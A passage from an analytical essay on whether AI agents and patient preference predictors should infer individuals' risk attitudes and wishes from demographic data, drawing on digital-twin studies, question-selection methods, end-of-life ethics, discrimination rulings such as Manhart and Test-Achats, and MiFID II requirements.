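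The richer data also narrowed some gaps in accuracy between groups. With demographic facts alone, the model was 6.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted level of education than for the worst. With interviews and surveys combined, that gap fell to 2.7 points. The gap by income fell from 3.7 to 2.6 points and the gap by political ideology from 7.9 to 5.2, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9. Interviews alone added 1.8 points to the gap by race. Accuracy was almost the same across genders under every method.

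The two-hour interviews and the surveys did not help the model predict what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error in the economic games was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The games tested sharing, trust and cooperation, so they are not direct tests of risk attitude, but they are closer to an agent's work than opinion questions are.

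### Twins that resemble their demographic group

Researchers call a language model that imitates one person a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave models people's answers to more than 500 questions, including 34 on economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with the people and their twins, and measured accuracy by how close an answer was to the person's own on the answer scale, with 1 for a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and models given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

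The twins ranked people better than the demographic versions did, with answers that correlated with the real ones at 0.20 compared with 0.15. Ranking is of limited use to an investment agent, though. If two people's true attitudes are 2 and 4 and their twins answer 3 and 5, the order is right but both people get too much risk. The twins also answered more like the demographic versions than like the people they were imitating, and they were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. A developer could collect 500 answers from Ana and still build an agent that treats her largely as a typical woman of her age and income.

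Park and colleagues repeated the test for stereotyping and got a better result. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the person's own answers more often than they matched a demographic prediction, by 3.6 percentage points. The newer model may have helped, but the questions also differed. Park and colleagues had the model predict survey answers from the same person's other survey answers, while Peng and colleagues asked about new topics such as hiring algorithms and online privacy. So past investment decisions should help an agent with the next investment more than a life story would.

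Other results are mixed. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 people from a German household survey. The best score for closeness was 0.788, and the highest correlation with people's real answers was 0.59. Adding more answers had diminishing returns. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models had a low average error on personality tests because their predictions stayed near typical scores, which makes them least accurate for people with unusual scores.

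Few of these studies test choices about risk. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that older ChatGPT models, given demographic facts about people, predicted more cautious lottery choices than those people made. Ellis and Huang's experiment is more encouraging, since seeing a person's past choices helped the agent predict later ones. But a standard economic formula with an adjustable level of risk aversion predicted just as well from the same choices, so a developer may not need a twin for simple gambles.

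The experiment's results also depended on the choice of model. When a person's written instructions and past choices pointed to different gambles, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. The same user could therefore end up with different risks because two companies had trained their models differently.

### Choosing the next question

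An agent learns little about a person from a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the answers to two easy choices, such as one where one lottery was plainly better, improved the agent's predictions by only 3 percentage points, about half as much as the answers to two harder choices.

Suppose an agent has to find the smallest guaranteed sum that a user would take instead of a 50 per cent chance of €100. It treats €10, €20 and so on up to €80 as equally likely. If it asks whether she would take €10, seven users in eight will say no, and that answer rules out only one of the eight values. If it asks about €40, half will say yes, and either answer rules out four. Three questions that each halve the remaining values are enough to find the right one. But if one answer in five is a mistake, even the best question yields only about 28 per cent as much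 information, and the agent needs more than ten questions.

A method called DOSE automates this by starting with an estimate of how preferences vary, updating it after each answer and picking the next question that should be most informative. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues report in *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* that it was about twice as accurate as established methods in simulations. Among 2,000 Americans, it was also faster, and its estimates were more stable over time. It found a stronger link between risk aversion and cognitive ability than other methods did, although the meta-analysis had attributed that link to errors. Even with better questions, it is still unclear how much of some people's apparent caution is confusion.

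Language models can choose questions too. In *BED-LLM* (2025), a model that picked informative questions about film tastes made better recommendations than one that asked questions without selecting them this way, though the users were simulated. *VISTA* (2026) adds a rule that ends the questions when the best remaining one would provide less than a set fraction of the information the first one could. In the example of Ana and Leo, the first answer reduces the average squared error by 2 points, the fourth by 0.2 and the fifth by 0.13. With a cut-off at a tenth of the first gain, the agent would stop after four answers. A sensible cut-off also depends on the stakes, since a restaurant booking warrants fewer than four questions and a pension probably warrants more.

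The questions that are easiest to answer may not be the most informative. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), people who watched videos of an assistive robot found it much less tiring to comment in their own words than to compare pairs of options. But Ellis and Huang's participants conveyed their attitudes to risk better through choices than in words. A description that Claude wrote from a person's choices predicted later choices almost as well as the original choices did. An agent could therefore offer a few hard choices, describe what it has inferred and invite corrections. The user's approval would not prove the description right, however. Ellis and Huang's participants picked the agent that would represent them better only 56 per cent of the time, not significantly better than chance.

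### What personal data leave unsolved

Even an agent that ignores gender must compare its user with other people. DOSE needs a starting estimate of how preferences vary, and *VISTA* predicts a user's answers with models fitted to other respondents. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' answers, its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. But the comparison is based on what the user has said and chosen, the kind of evidence Eidelson thinks respect requires.

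Behaviour can also stand in for gender. Suppose women average 4.8 on the risk scale and men 5.2, and that 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men buy a certain magazine that is otherwise unrelated to risk. An agent given only the purchase data will estimate 4.88 for buyers and 5.12 for everybody else. Women's starting settings will then average 0.14 points below men's, about a third of the full gap, and men who buy the magazine will get the lower setting too. A dozen independent clues like this would recreate nearly the whole gap.

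The developer can detect such a stand-in by looking at women and men separately, which is possible only if the company records gender. If women who buy the magazine are no more cautious than other women, and the same holds for men, the purchase is evidence only of gender. If people who sold their shares in the last crash are more cautious within both groups, the sale is evidence of their attitude to risk.

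Past choices may also reflect what a person could afford. Suppose the value a woman places on an extra euro is inversely proportional to what she has, so it is worth twice as much to her when she has €1,000 as when she has €2,000. If she maximises expected utility, she will refuse a coin toss that wins €200 or loses €100 whenever she has less than €200, and accept it whenever she has more. An agent that learned from her choices when she had €150 would record her as cautious. If it kept refusing such bets after she found a well-paid job, it would be investing her money as if she were still poor. It can avoid this only by recording how much she had when she made each choice.

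Bad advice has similar effects on a portfolio. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that an agent may treat a choice as a rejection of alternatives the user never looked at. Asking the user why she holds her current funds could resolve both problems.

Close observation also reduces privacy. The interviewer in Park and colleagues' study asked about childhood, family and arrests. The interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions used in the test, and grounds for the model to infer answers to about four in ten. Someone who agrees to talk about work and family therefore reveals views on subjects they never mention. Much of this disclosure may be unnecessary. When the researchers removed 80 per cent of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent, and the agents kept about three-quarters of their advantage over agents built from demographic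 facts.

Participants in that study consented to academic use, and the researchers have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them. Companies may not need an interview to simulate a customer. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose an existing survey because it resembles the records firms already collect through loyalty programmes and customer databases. A firm could build a twin from such records without asking the customer about risk.

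Inferring more about people than they state in their answers may not improve predictions. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, summarised 100 people's survey histories in several ways. Adding a profile of their preferences, including their attitudes to risk, raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Letting the model also draw inferences from demographic facts and across answers brought no significant gain, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. In the most intrusive version, the researchers told the model to doubt people who described themselves as calm but reported symptoms of anxiety. An investment agent that worked this way might give less weight to Ana's 7 because she sleeps badly, and she would have reason to resent that even if it improved the agent's predictions.

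### Four ways to start

Whether a default or a question works better depends on how typical the user is. Suppose again that women average 4.8 and men 5.2, that the variance within each group is 4, and that the error in a single answer also has a variance of 4. The table shows the average squared error for users with particular true attitudes.

| Starting point | Typical user (5) | Bold woman (9) | Bold man (9) | All users |
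|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting for everybody (5) | 0 | 16 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Average for the user's gender | 0.04 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| One answer, taken at face value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| One answer, averaged with 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |

The first three methods are about equally accurate overall, but their errors affect different people. The uniform default is perfect for typical users and very poor for unusual ones. The group default is even less accurate than the uniform one for bold women and cautious men. Taking a person's answer at face value spreads the errors evenly, and averaging that answer with 5 halves the overall error.

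Letting people choose from a menu of ready-made agents would work about as well as taking their self-ratings at face value if they chose as erratically as they rate themselves. They may choose more carefully if the menu shows consequences, such as a portfolio's worst past loss. The company also learns little about the user from a menu choice, but a menu cannot help someone whose preferred option the developer left out.

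Averaging also makes the agent too cautious for a bold woman who answers 9 and means it, because it will set her at 7 unless she can see the setting and raise it. A short question followed by a visible setting would take most users less than a minute, but the question has to come before the first investment, because pension savers seldom return to change a default. For users who skip the question, the average across all users is a better starting point than their group's average, which gains almost nothing and moves bold women's settings further from what they want.

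## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

An unconscious patient cannot answer questions about risk. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide for themselves when key medical decisions arise, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Most people have not completed an advance directive, a document that records which treatments they would want. Doctors therefore usually rely on a surrogate, often a close relative, who tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. If group averages can ever justify a decision about one person, they should do so when the patient cannot decide and has left no instructions.

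### A survey instead of an answer

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, examined whether a computer program, the Patient Preference Predictor, could help make such decisions. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of the public which treatments they would want in imagined medical situations, and record facts such as their age, sex and insurance status. The program would use the correlations between these facts and people's answers to estimate how likely a patient is to want a particular treatment.

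An earlier version of the idea appeared in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). In its main example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease catches pneumonia. If 90 per cent of similar men would refuse antibiotics in his condition, his doctors have good evidence that he would too.

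A hospital could show the prediction to the relatives, follow it unless they object, or follow it regardless. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, mentions a survey in which 78.9 per cent of patients wanted such data to play some part in decisions about them. Only 7 per cent wanted the program to override their family's objections. Sharadin adds that Rid and Wendler themselves warned of stereotyping.

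### Resuscitation as a gamble

Fewer than 20 of every 100 patients whose hearts stop in hospital survive to discharge, and about 40 per cent of the survivors have substantial neurological damage. If we round the number of survivors to 20, then 80 patients die, 12 recover well and 8 survive with damage. Suppose a patient assigns a utility of 1 to a good recovery, 0 to death and −0.5 to damaged survival, which she considers worse than death. The expected utility of resuscitation is 0.12 × 1 + 0.08 × (−0.5) = 0.08, so she should accept it if she is neutral about risk. If she squares her chances, as in Buchak's theory, the value of resuscitation is −0.5 + 0.92² × 0.5 + 0.12² × 1, or about −0.06, and she should refuse it.

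Her attitude to risk matters here only because she thinks some kinds of survival are worse than death. Someone who would rather survive in any condition risks only the unpleasantness of the treatment. But many patients share her view. According to the review *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, most seriously ill patients would not choose treatment if they would survive with severe functional or cognitive impairment.

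Writers on the predictor seldom discuss risk attitudes directly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, come close when they write that if no treatment is clearly best, the choice depends on how the patient would weigh risks, benefits and outcomes. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, counts a patient's earlier reflections on risk tolerance as relevant evidence. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, who defend the predictor, list a patient's level of risk-taking among the facts it could use. None of them explains how to separate a patient's attitude to risk from the patient's view of death and disability, and the original studies did not try to measure attitudes to risk.

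People's answers to a survey about resuscitation also depend on what they believe about the odds. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues studied 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over because people may ask for resuscitation due to false beliefs about survival. The cautious patient in the example would accept resuscitation if she wrongly believed that 60 in 100 patients recovered well and 8 survived with damage. A program trained on answers like hers would repeat her mistake, but a doctor who spoke to her beforehand could correct it.

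### Relatives compared with one rule for everybody

The main argument for the predictor is that relatives often guess wrong. Shalowitz and colleagues describe a review of 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent.

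Shalowitz and colleagues then used opinion surveys to build a simple rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

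The rule uses no information about the patient's age, sex, religion or education, so it makes the same prediction for everyone with the same medical prospects. Its success supports a uniform default based on a survey and does not show that sorting patients into groups improves predictions. Earp and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a predictor using "only basic demographic data" might match relatives' accuracy, but this comparison cannot support that claim.

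The comparison also did not really test the 1 per cent threshold. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so Shalowitz and colleagues had the rule predict refusal whenever a scenario described the patient's chances negatively, for example by calling recovery "unlikely". But an "unlikely" recovery could easily have a 10 per cent chance, and the rule as written would then predict that the patient would want treatment.

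The threshold matters to people like the imagined grandfather in the 2026 article by Earp and colleagues, who has views about treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery. If he would refuse treatment below that point, the 1 per cent rule would have his doctors treat him against his wishes at 10 per cent. Even if they knew his threshold, they could not infer his attitude to risk from it, because the threshold also depends on how he rates survival with damage. If full recovery is worth 1 and death 0, a risk-neutral man would have that threshold if he rated damaged survival at about −0.33, and a man who squared the chance of full recovery when weighing the outcomes would have it if he rated damaged survival at about −0.07.

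Comparing surrogates with random guessing also makes them look better than they are. Howard and colleagues, in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, cite accuracies of 54 to 68 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. But someone who knew only the most common answer could often beat guessing easily. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered four choices after an imagined stroke. The last column below, calculated from the study's results, shows how accurate it would be to predict the most common answer for every patient.

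| Alternative to the choice of a clot-dissolving drug | Surrogates correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| A trial that adapts as results come in | 49% | 58% |

Surrogates in the study agreed with patients 76.5 per cent of the time overall. But kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, so the surrogates showed little knowledge of how their own relative differed from other patients.

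In the first three choices, patients gave the less common answer 67 times, and surrogates predicted 12 of those answers correctly. A rule based on the most common answer would have got all 67 wrong, but it is more accurate than surrogates overall because it makes fewer mistakes about typical patients. A predictor that used demographic facts could identify some patients with unusual wishes, but not those who differ from their own group. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* points out that predictions are weakest for people whose wishes are atypical of their age or gender and for people whom the training data represent poorly, for instance because of migration.

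In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), a Swiss team used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether they would want resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, another added information of the kind found in health records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's wishes better than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. That is an improvement for patients whose partners would otherwise have to guess, but partners are a weak standard. To measure how much of the improvement comes from sorting people into groups, one would have to compare the demographic model with a predictor that always gives the most common answer.

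### Bare statistical evidence

An accurate prediction might still be the wrong kind of reason for a decision about one person. In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) compares the predictor with a well-known legal puzzle. A blue bus hits a woman's car. One company runs 99 per cent of the blue buses in her city and a second company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the second company. Even so, the first company probably owned it, and a civil court needs only a preponderance of the evidence. Yet the overwhelming majority of American courts would not find against the first company on this basis, and would want evidence about this particular bus.

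Sharadin then describes a medical case that no supporter of the predictor defends. A patient has stated in an advance directive that she does not want extensive palliative care, but her doctors provide it because 99.94 per cent of people with her demographic characteristics want it. She seems to have a serious complaint, even if the doctors' judgment about what she wants is more likely to be correct than her directive.

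They could well be right. Suppose one person in 100 fills in the form wrongly. Among a million people like her, 600 do not want the care, and 594 of them say so. The other 999,400 want it, but 9,994 of them refuse it by mistake. So only about 6 per cent of the people whose directives refuse the care really mean it.

The conflict in Sharadin's case requires group statistics far stronger than any that researchers have found for treatment choices or attitudes to risk. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. With the same rate of mistakes as in Sharadin's case, somebody whose directive asks for life support in that condition really wants it about 97 per cent of the time, so a doctor who cared only about accuracy would follow the directive too.

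Sharadin considers two explanations of the patient's complaint. On the first, her doctors violate her autonomy by treating her wishes as if her group membership had caused them, when she may have formed them for her own reasons. On the second, the complaint rests on a misunderstanding. A dinner guest may bring wine because his host listens to National Public Radio (NPR) and he has heard that its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. He need not think that the radio made her like wine. If he says only "I know you listen to NPR", she may feel insulted, but he can explain that he was trying to bring something she would enjoy. Sharadin leans towards the second explanation, but concludes only that anyone who accepts the objection in court should accept it in hospital.

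Jardas and colleagues doubt that the two cases are so alike. In court, the statistics have to overturn a presumption that the defendant is not liable. Doctors would consult the predictor when neither medicine nor the patient's known wishes favours one treatment, so often there is no presumption to overturn. The program can also use every relevant fact, and relatives can add evidence unless the hospital makes its prediction binding. The verdict also takes money from the bus company to compensate somebody else, whereas the prediction is meant to get the patient what she wants.

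That last difference depends on the hospital's motives. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients, and 21 supported the idea of a predictor. A common worry was that it might be biased against minorities or help hospitals deny expensive care. A hospital that used predictions to save money would be sorting patients for its own purposes, and the patients could not protest.

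### Which facts should count

The philosopher Stephen John raises a different objection, that a prediction may not fit how the patient understands herself. An elderly, observant Catholic may see her faith, but never her age, as a reason for her medical choices. On John's view, predicting her wishes from her religion would fit that understanding, unlike predicting them from her age. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the strongest form of this view, which would limit surrogates to the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have used.

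John's test and Munch and Knudsen's test both make a default based on age easier to defend than one based on gender, since few women would say they hold bonds because they are women.

Sharadin's 2019 article discusses a harder case. Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man with advanced throat cancer, cannot speak and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that Black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and wonders whether Mr T would want a feeding tube and an opening in his windpipe. Sharadin thinks a predictor should use facts that are central to people's identity, as religion often is, and ignore peripheral ones, such as whether they prefer American football to basketball, even if these predict just as well. It should also exclude preferences that rest on certain false beliefs, such as an abuse victim's belief that she deserves to suffer.

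Reasonable people will disagree about which facts to include and how to weigh them, so Sharadin suggests giving equal weight to competing reasonable models. This may not satisfy the people who disagree. Suppose a model that includes race gives Mr T a 70 per cent chance of wanting the procedures, and one that leaves it out gives him 45 per cent. The average is 57.5 per cent, so his doctors go ahead. Anyone who thought race should play no part will point out that including it changed the decision.

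Jardas and colleagues reply to John that the predictor uses a fact about the patient as evidence of what the patient wants, not as a reason for wanting it. In their example, Suarez has to choose a treatment for Tilquin, who did not want anyone to take her birthplace into account. The program has a 75 per cent chance of identifying the treatment she would want if it uses her birthplace, and a 55 per cent chance if it does not. They argue that respect for her autonomy favours using her birthplace, because the treatment, unlike Suarez's reasoning, becomes part of her life. Her wish about the method still has some weight, as a separate consideration.

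This argument is persuasive when the gain in accuracy is 20 percentage points, but in the survey test by Park and colleagues, all the demographic facts combined improved predictions by only about one point. With a gain that small, Suarez might as well respect Tilquin's wish.

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds the defence by Jardas and colleagues convincing but thinks it overlooks how strongly many people may care about the way others predict their preferences, as well as whether the prediction is right. A hospital could meet much of this objection by asking people in advance which facts it may use, although people who can answer that can usually say something about treatment too.

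### A model trained on one patient

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed in 2024 relying on the patient's own words and choices. Their personalised predictor, or P4, would be a language model trained further on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts and health records. People could also answer medical questionnaires in advance or make test choices between treatments in an app. The developers could give this medical evidence more influence than, say, shopping records by training the model on it more times. The model would predict which treatments the patient wanted, how she wanted others to decide for her, and how sure she was.

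Such a model could in principle help people whose wishes are unusual for their group. It would also use evidence of how they had shaped their own lives, which matters on Eidelson's account of treating people as individuals. But a language model has already learned from text by millions of other people, and Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, whose criticism Earp and colleagues discuss, warn that it might fall back on the most common views in that text. If it did, the family would get those common views written in the patient's style.

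Marchegiani turns this worry into a dilemma. If the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, the family should read them directly, because a trained model doesn't preserve when she said something, to whom, or whether she was joking. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce a confident answer, based on patterns among other people. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources.

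This is a good way to handle explicit statements, but the dilemma leaves out evidence that is relevant but not decisive. For example, a patient may have twice refused risky operations without ever discussing resuscitation. Ellis and Huang found that a model could use people's past choices between gambles to predict later ones, even though no earlier choice gave the answer directly. A search tool could show the family the two refusals, but they would have to work out what the refusals implied, and relatives are not very good at that.

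Earp and colleagues replied to their critics in 2026, agreeing that somebody should build and test the model. They cite the 85 per cent figure from the interview study by Park and colleagues, although that study mainly tested social attitudes, not medical choices. Their own prototype was still unfinished in April 2026. Despite their doubts, Starke and Jox had helped to develop the Swiss models, which used survey data instead of a language model trained on one person's writing. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no hospital had adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years after the first proposal.

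These predictions will remain difficult to test. Researchers can compare them with what healthy people say about imagined illnesses, but a patient who dies cannot confirm that the doctors chose correctly, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. A better predictor would also not help patients who have stated their wishes if nobody acts on them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' medical records agreed with their expressed preferences only 30.2 per cent of the time.

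### When the person can answer

The best argument for the predictor is that a patient such as Mr T cannot speak, has left no instructions and has nobody to speak for him. His doctors have to act, and a weak clue about his wishes may be better than none. But Ana, who has just installed an investment app, can say how much risk she wants, refuse a proposed portfolio, and complain if the agent gets it wrong. Her corrections also show the developer where its estimates fail, which doctors can seldom learn from a patient who dies.

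Questions can also help people work out what they want. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes a prototype agent that 15 people trained to make medical decisions for them. After seeing how it handled up to five scenarios, nine revised at least one preference they had given it. One participant lowered both the pain and the cost they would accept from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be a burdensome way to prolong life. A program that perfectly predicted these people's first answers would have given several of them something they no longer wanted.

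A developer who cites the Patient Preference Predictor to defend demographic defaults therefore has two problems. The predictor's supporters justify it by the patient's inability to answer, but an AI agent can ask most of its users what they want. The 2007 accuracy result also came from a rule that treated everyone alike, so it gives the developer some reason to survey users and start new ones from a common setting, but no reason to make Ana's setting lower than Leo's.

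Some users will become unreachable after they have set up an agent. Share prices may collapse while Ana is on a long flight, or she may develop dementia while the agent is managing her savings. The developer can ask her in advance what the agent should do if it cannot reach her. Earp and colleagues report that some commentators have suggested a similar use for the personalised predictor, which could draft an advance directive for a healthy person to correct and approve. A draft may influence what a person decides, so the agent should ask Ana for her own answer before showing her its guess.

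## Courts and regulators on judging people by group

Hospitals have not adopted preference predictors, but employers, insurers and lenders have long priced and sorted people by group, and some of those people have sued. The three cases below concern risk level, because the organisation wanted to predict what a person would cost it. None of the judges had to decide how much risk anyone was willing to take. Investment regulators do have rules on willingness to take risk, and they expect firms to ask the client about it.

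### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), female employees challenged a pension plan that made them contribute 14.84 per cent more each month than comparable men, which reduced their take-home pay. The Department charged women more because mortality tables and its own records showed that they would live a few years longer on average, so their pensions would cost more. The women relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay because of sex.

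The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women as a class live longer than men but still ruled for the women. It held that even "a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying someone whom it does not fit. If a job requires height, an employer may not turn away a tall woman because most women are too short. Many of the Department's female employees would die younger than the average man, and they would have taken home less pay throughout their careers without getting anything back for it in retirement.

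The Department argued that if women paid the same as men, men would subsidise them. The Court replied that group insurance always involves subsidies, as when healthy people pay for the treatment of the sick, or unmarried workers for the pensions of married ones. It added that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy between races, and that Congress had ruled out dividing workers by either race or sex. The Court also rejected the Department's claim that it had charged for longevity rather than for sex, because longevity depends on many things and sex was the only one the Department had used to calculate the 14.84 per cent.

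Chief Justice Burger dissented on this point. He argued that a strong applicant can prove wrong an employer who thinks women are too weak for heavy work, but nobody can show in advance that she will die early. He saw nothing wrong with applying reliable statistics where an employer cannot tailor a plan to the individual. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, also thought it unrealistic to demand individual analysis in insurance.

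The Court limited what its ruling would cost pension funds. It cancelled the refunds a lower court had ordered and said an employer could still make equal contributions for everyone and let retirees buy their own pensions on the open market. Burger called this anomalous because the insurers selling those pensions could charge by sex. In 1983 the Court narrowed this exception by ruling that an employer's own plan could not pay women smaller monthly pensions. Title VII covers employment, so neither ruling applies to an investment app that Ana downloads on her own.

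Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, argues that the right to individual treatment in American law protects people only from judgements based on traits that the law singles out, such as race and sex. An employer who irrationally dislikes people from St. Louis probably breaks no discrimination law. Where the right applies, good results for the group are no defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employer used a written test that kept two minority employees from promotion. It pointed out that, among those who passed, it had promoted minority candidates at a higher rate than white ones. The Court answered that the statute protects the individual employee. A developer who defended women's default settings as correct on average would be making an argument similar to the employer's.

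### Insurance premiums in the European Union

A 2004 EU directive banned different insurance premiums for men and women in new contracts from December 2007. But it let countries exempt types of insurance for which accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, and it set no end date for the exemption. Belgium used the exemption for life insurance. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law.

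In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption from equal premiums for men and women, with effect from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive's purpose was equal premiums, so it already assumed that men and women were in comparable situations, and an exemption that could last indefinitely worked against that purpose. This narrow reasoning meant the Court did not need to decide whether sound statistics could ever justify unequal treatment.

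Kokott (2010) was the Advocate General in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, an adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges. She accepted that insurers can seldom predict what will happen to one person and may therefore assess people in groups. But she said no insurer could charge by skin colour, even if it predicted skin cancer, and she thought sex deserved the same protection because nobody can influence it. She considered age different because it changes over everyone's life.

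Kokott's most useful argument for this subject is that neither practical difficulty nor cost can justify using sex as a "substitute criterion". How long people live also depends on their work, diet, drug use and social circumstances, but insurers preferred to use sex because those facts are harder to record and check. One of her examples was the difference between men's and women's propensity to take risks when driving. This is the closest any of the three cases comes to considering attitudes to risk, and even here the insurer cares about risk-taking only because it leads to accidents.

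### A loan refused in Finland

In July 2015 a Finnish man tried to buy building materials online, and the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused to finance the purchase. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes him as a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area, with no missed payments on record. When he asked why, the company first said it did not have to give a reason.

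Since the man had no bad credit history, his score came from his place of residence, gender, age and first language. The scoring system gave points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Svea Ekonomi never looked into his income. Castro's counterfactual test is unusually easy to apply here, because the man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language.

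Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company on 21 March 2018. It agreed that lenders may assess creditworthiness in order to make a profit, but held that they must assess the applicant's own income, debts, assets and payment history, and may not refuse somebody solely because of how other people have behaved. The tribunal accepted that age might be relevant for young applicants with short credit histories. It found that scoring by language would in practice separate people along ethnic lines, and that the company had no evidence that where people lived showed whether they could repay. EU law already barred the use of gender.

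The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. Svea Ekonomi had defended its method on economic grounds, according to a statement by Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The ombudsman believed other lenders were using the same method. The company announced an appeal but never filed one.

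### From what people cost to what they want

In these cases the disputed treatment was plainly worse for somebody, since almost everyone would rather pay a lower premium or get the loan. People want different risk settings, so a 4 is better than a 7 for someone who wants a 4. This matters legally, as the EU directive defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of sex. Ana's treatment might meet that definition, because she and Leo both answered 7 and only her setting dropped as low as 5.5. A cautious woman whom the agent starts at a cautious setting would find it hard to say how she was worse off.

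The parties' interests also differ. The Finnish applicant would have welcomed a mistake in his favour, whereas Ana wants her agent's guess to be right and may not mind if the agent uses her gender to make it. The argument about subsidies doesn't apply here, because no other user pays for Ana's choice.

Other parts of the reasoning apply more strongly to an agent than they did to the original defendants. Gender is a substitute criterion for risk attitude in Kokott's sense, and information about a person's risk attitude is far easier to collect than information about a lifetime of diet and work. An agent can meet the Finnish tribunal's demand that a lender look at the applicant himself by asking a question or two. Even Burger's dissent doesn't support the developer. He defended group statistics where nobody can tailor a plan to the individual or disprove the prediction in time, but Ana can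 disprove a guess about her preferences as soon as she sees it.

The rule about true generalisations in *Manhart* also applies to a group-based default, but a court that followed the case in spirit would have more reason to object to how long the default lasts than to its existence. The women in Los Angeles had to pay their surcharge for as long as they worked, which did much more harm than a default that Ana can change in the first minute.

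### Investment firms have to ask

MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, requires a firm that gives investment advice or manages a client's portfolio to obtain information about the client's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives, including risk tolerance. Its recommendations must suit both the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. If Ana rates her willingness to take risks at 7 but will need the money for a house next spring, the firm must not put it all in shares merely because of her rating.

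If the firm does not obtain this information, the European Commission's 2017 regulation on how to apply the directive forbids it to make a recommendation, so it cannot substitute the average for women of Ana's age. The same regulation makes the firm fully responsible for the assessment when an automated system carries it out.

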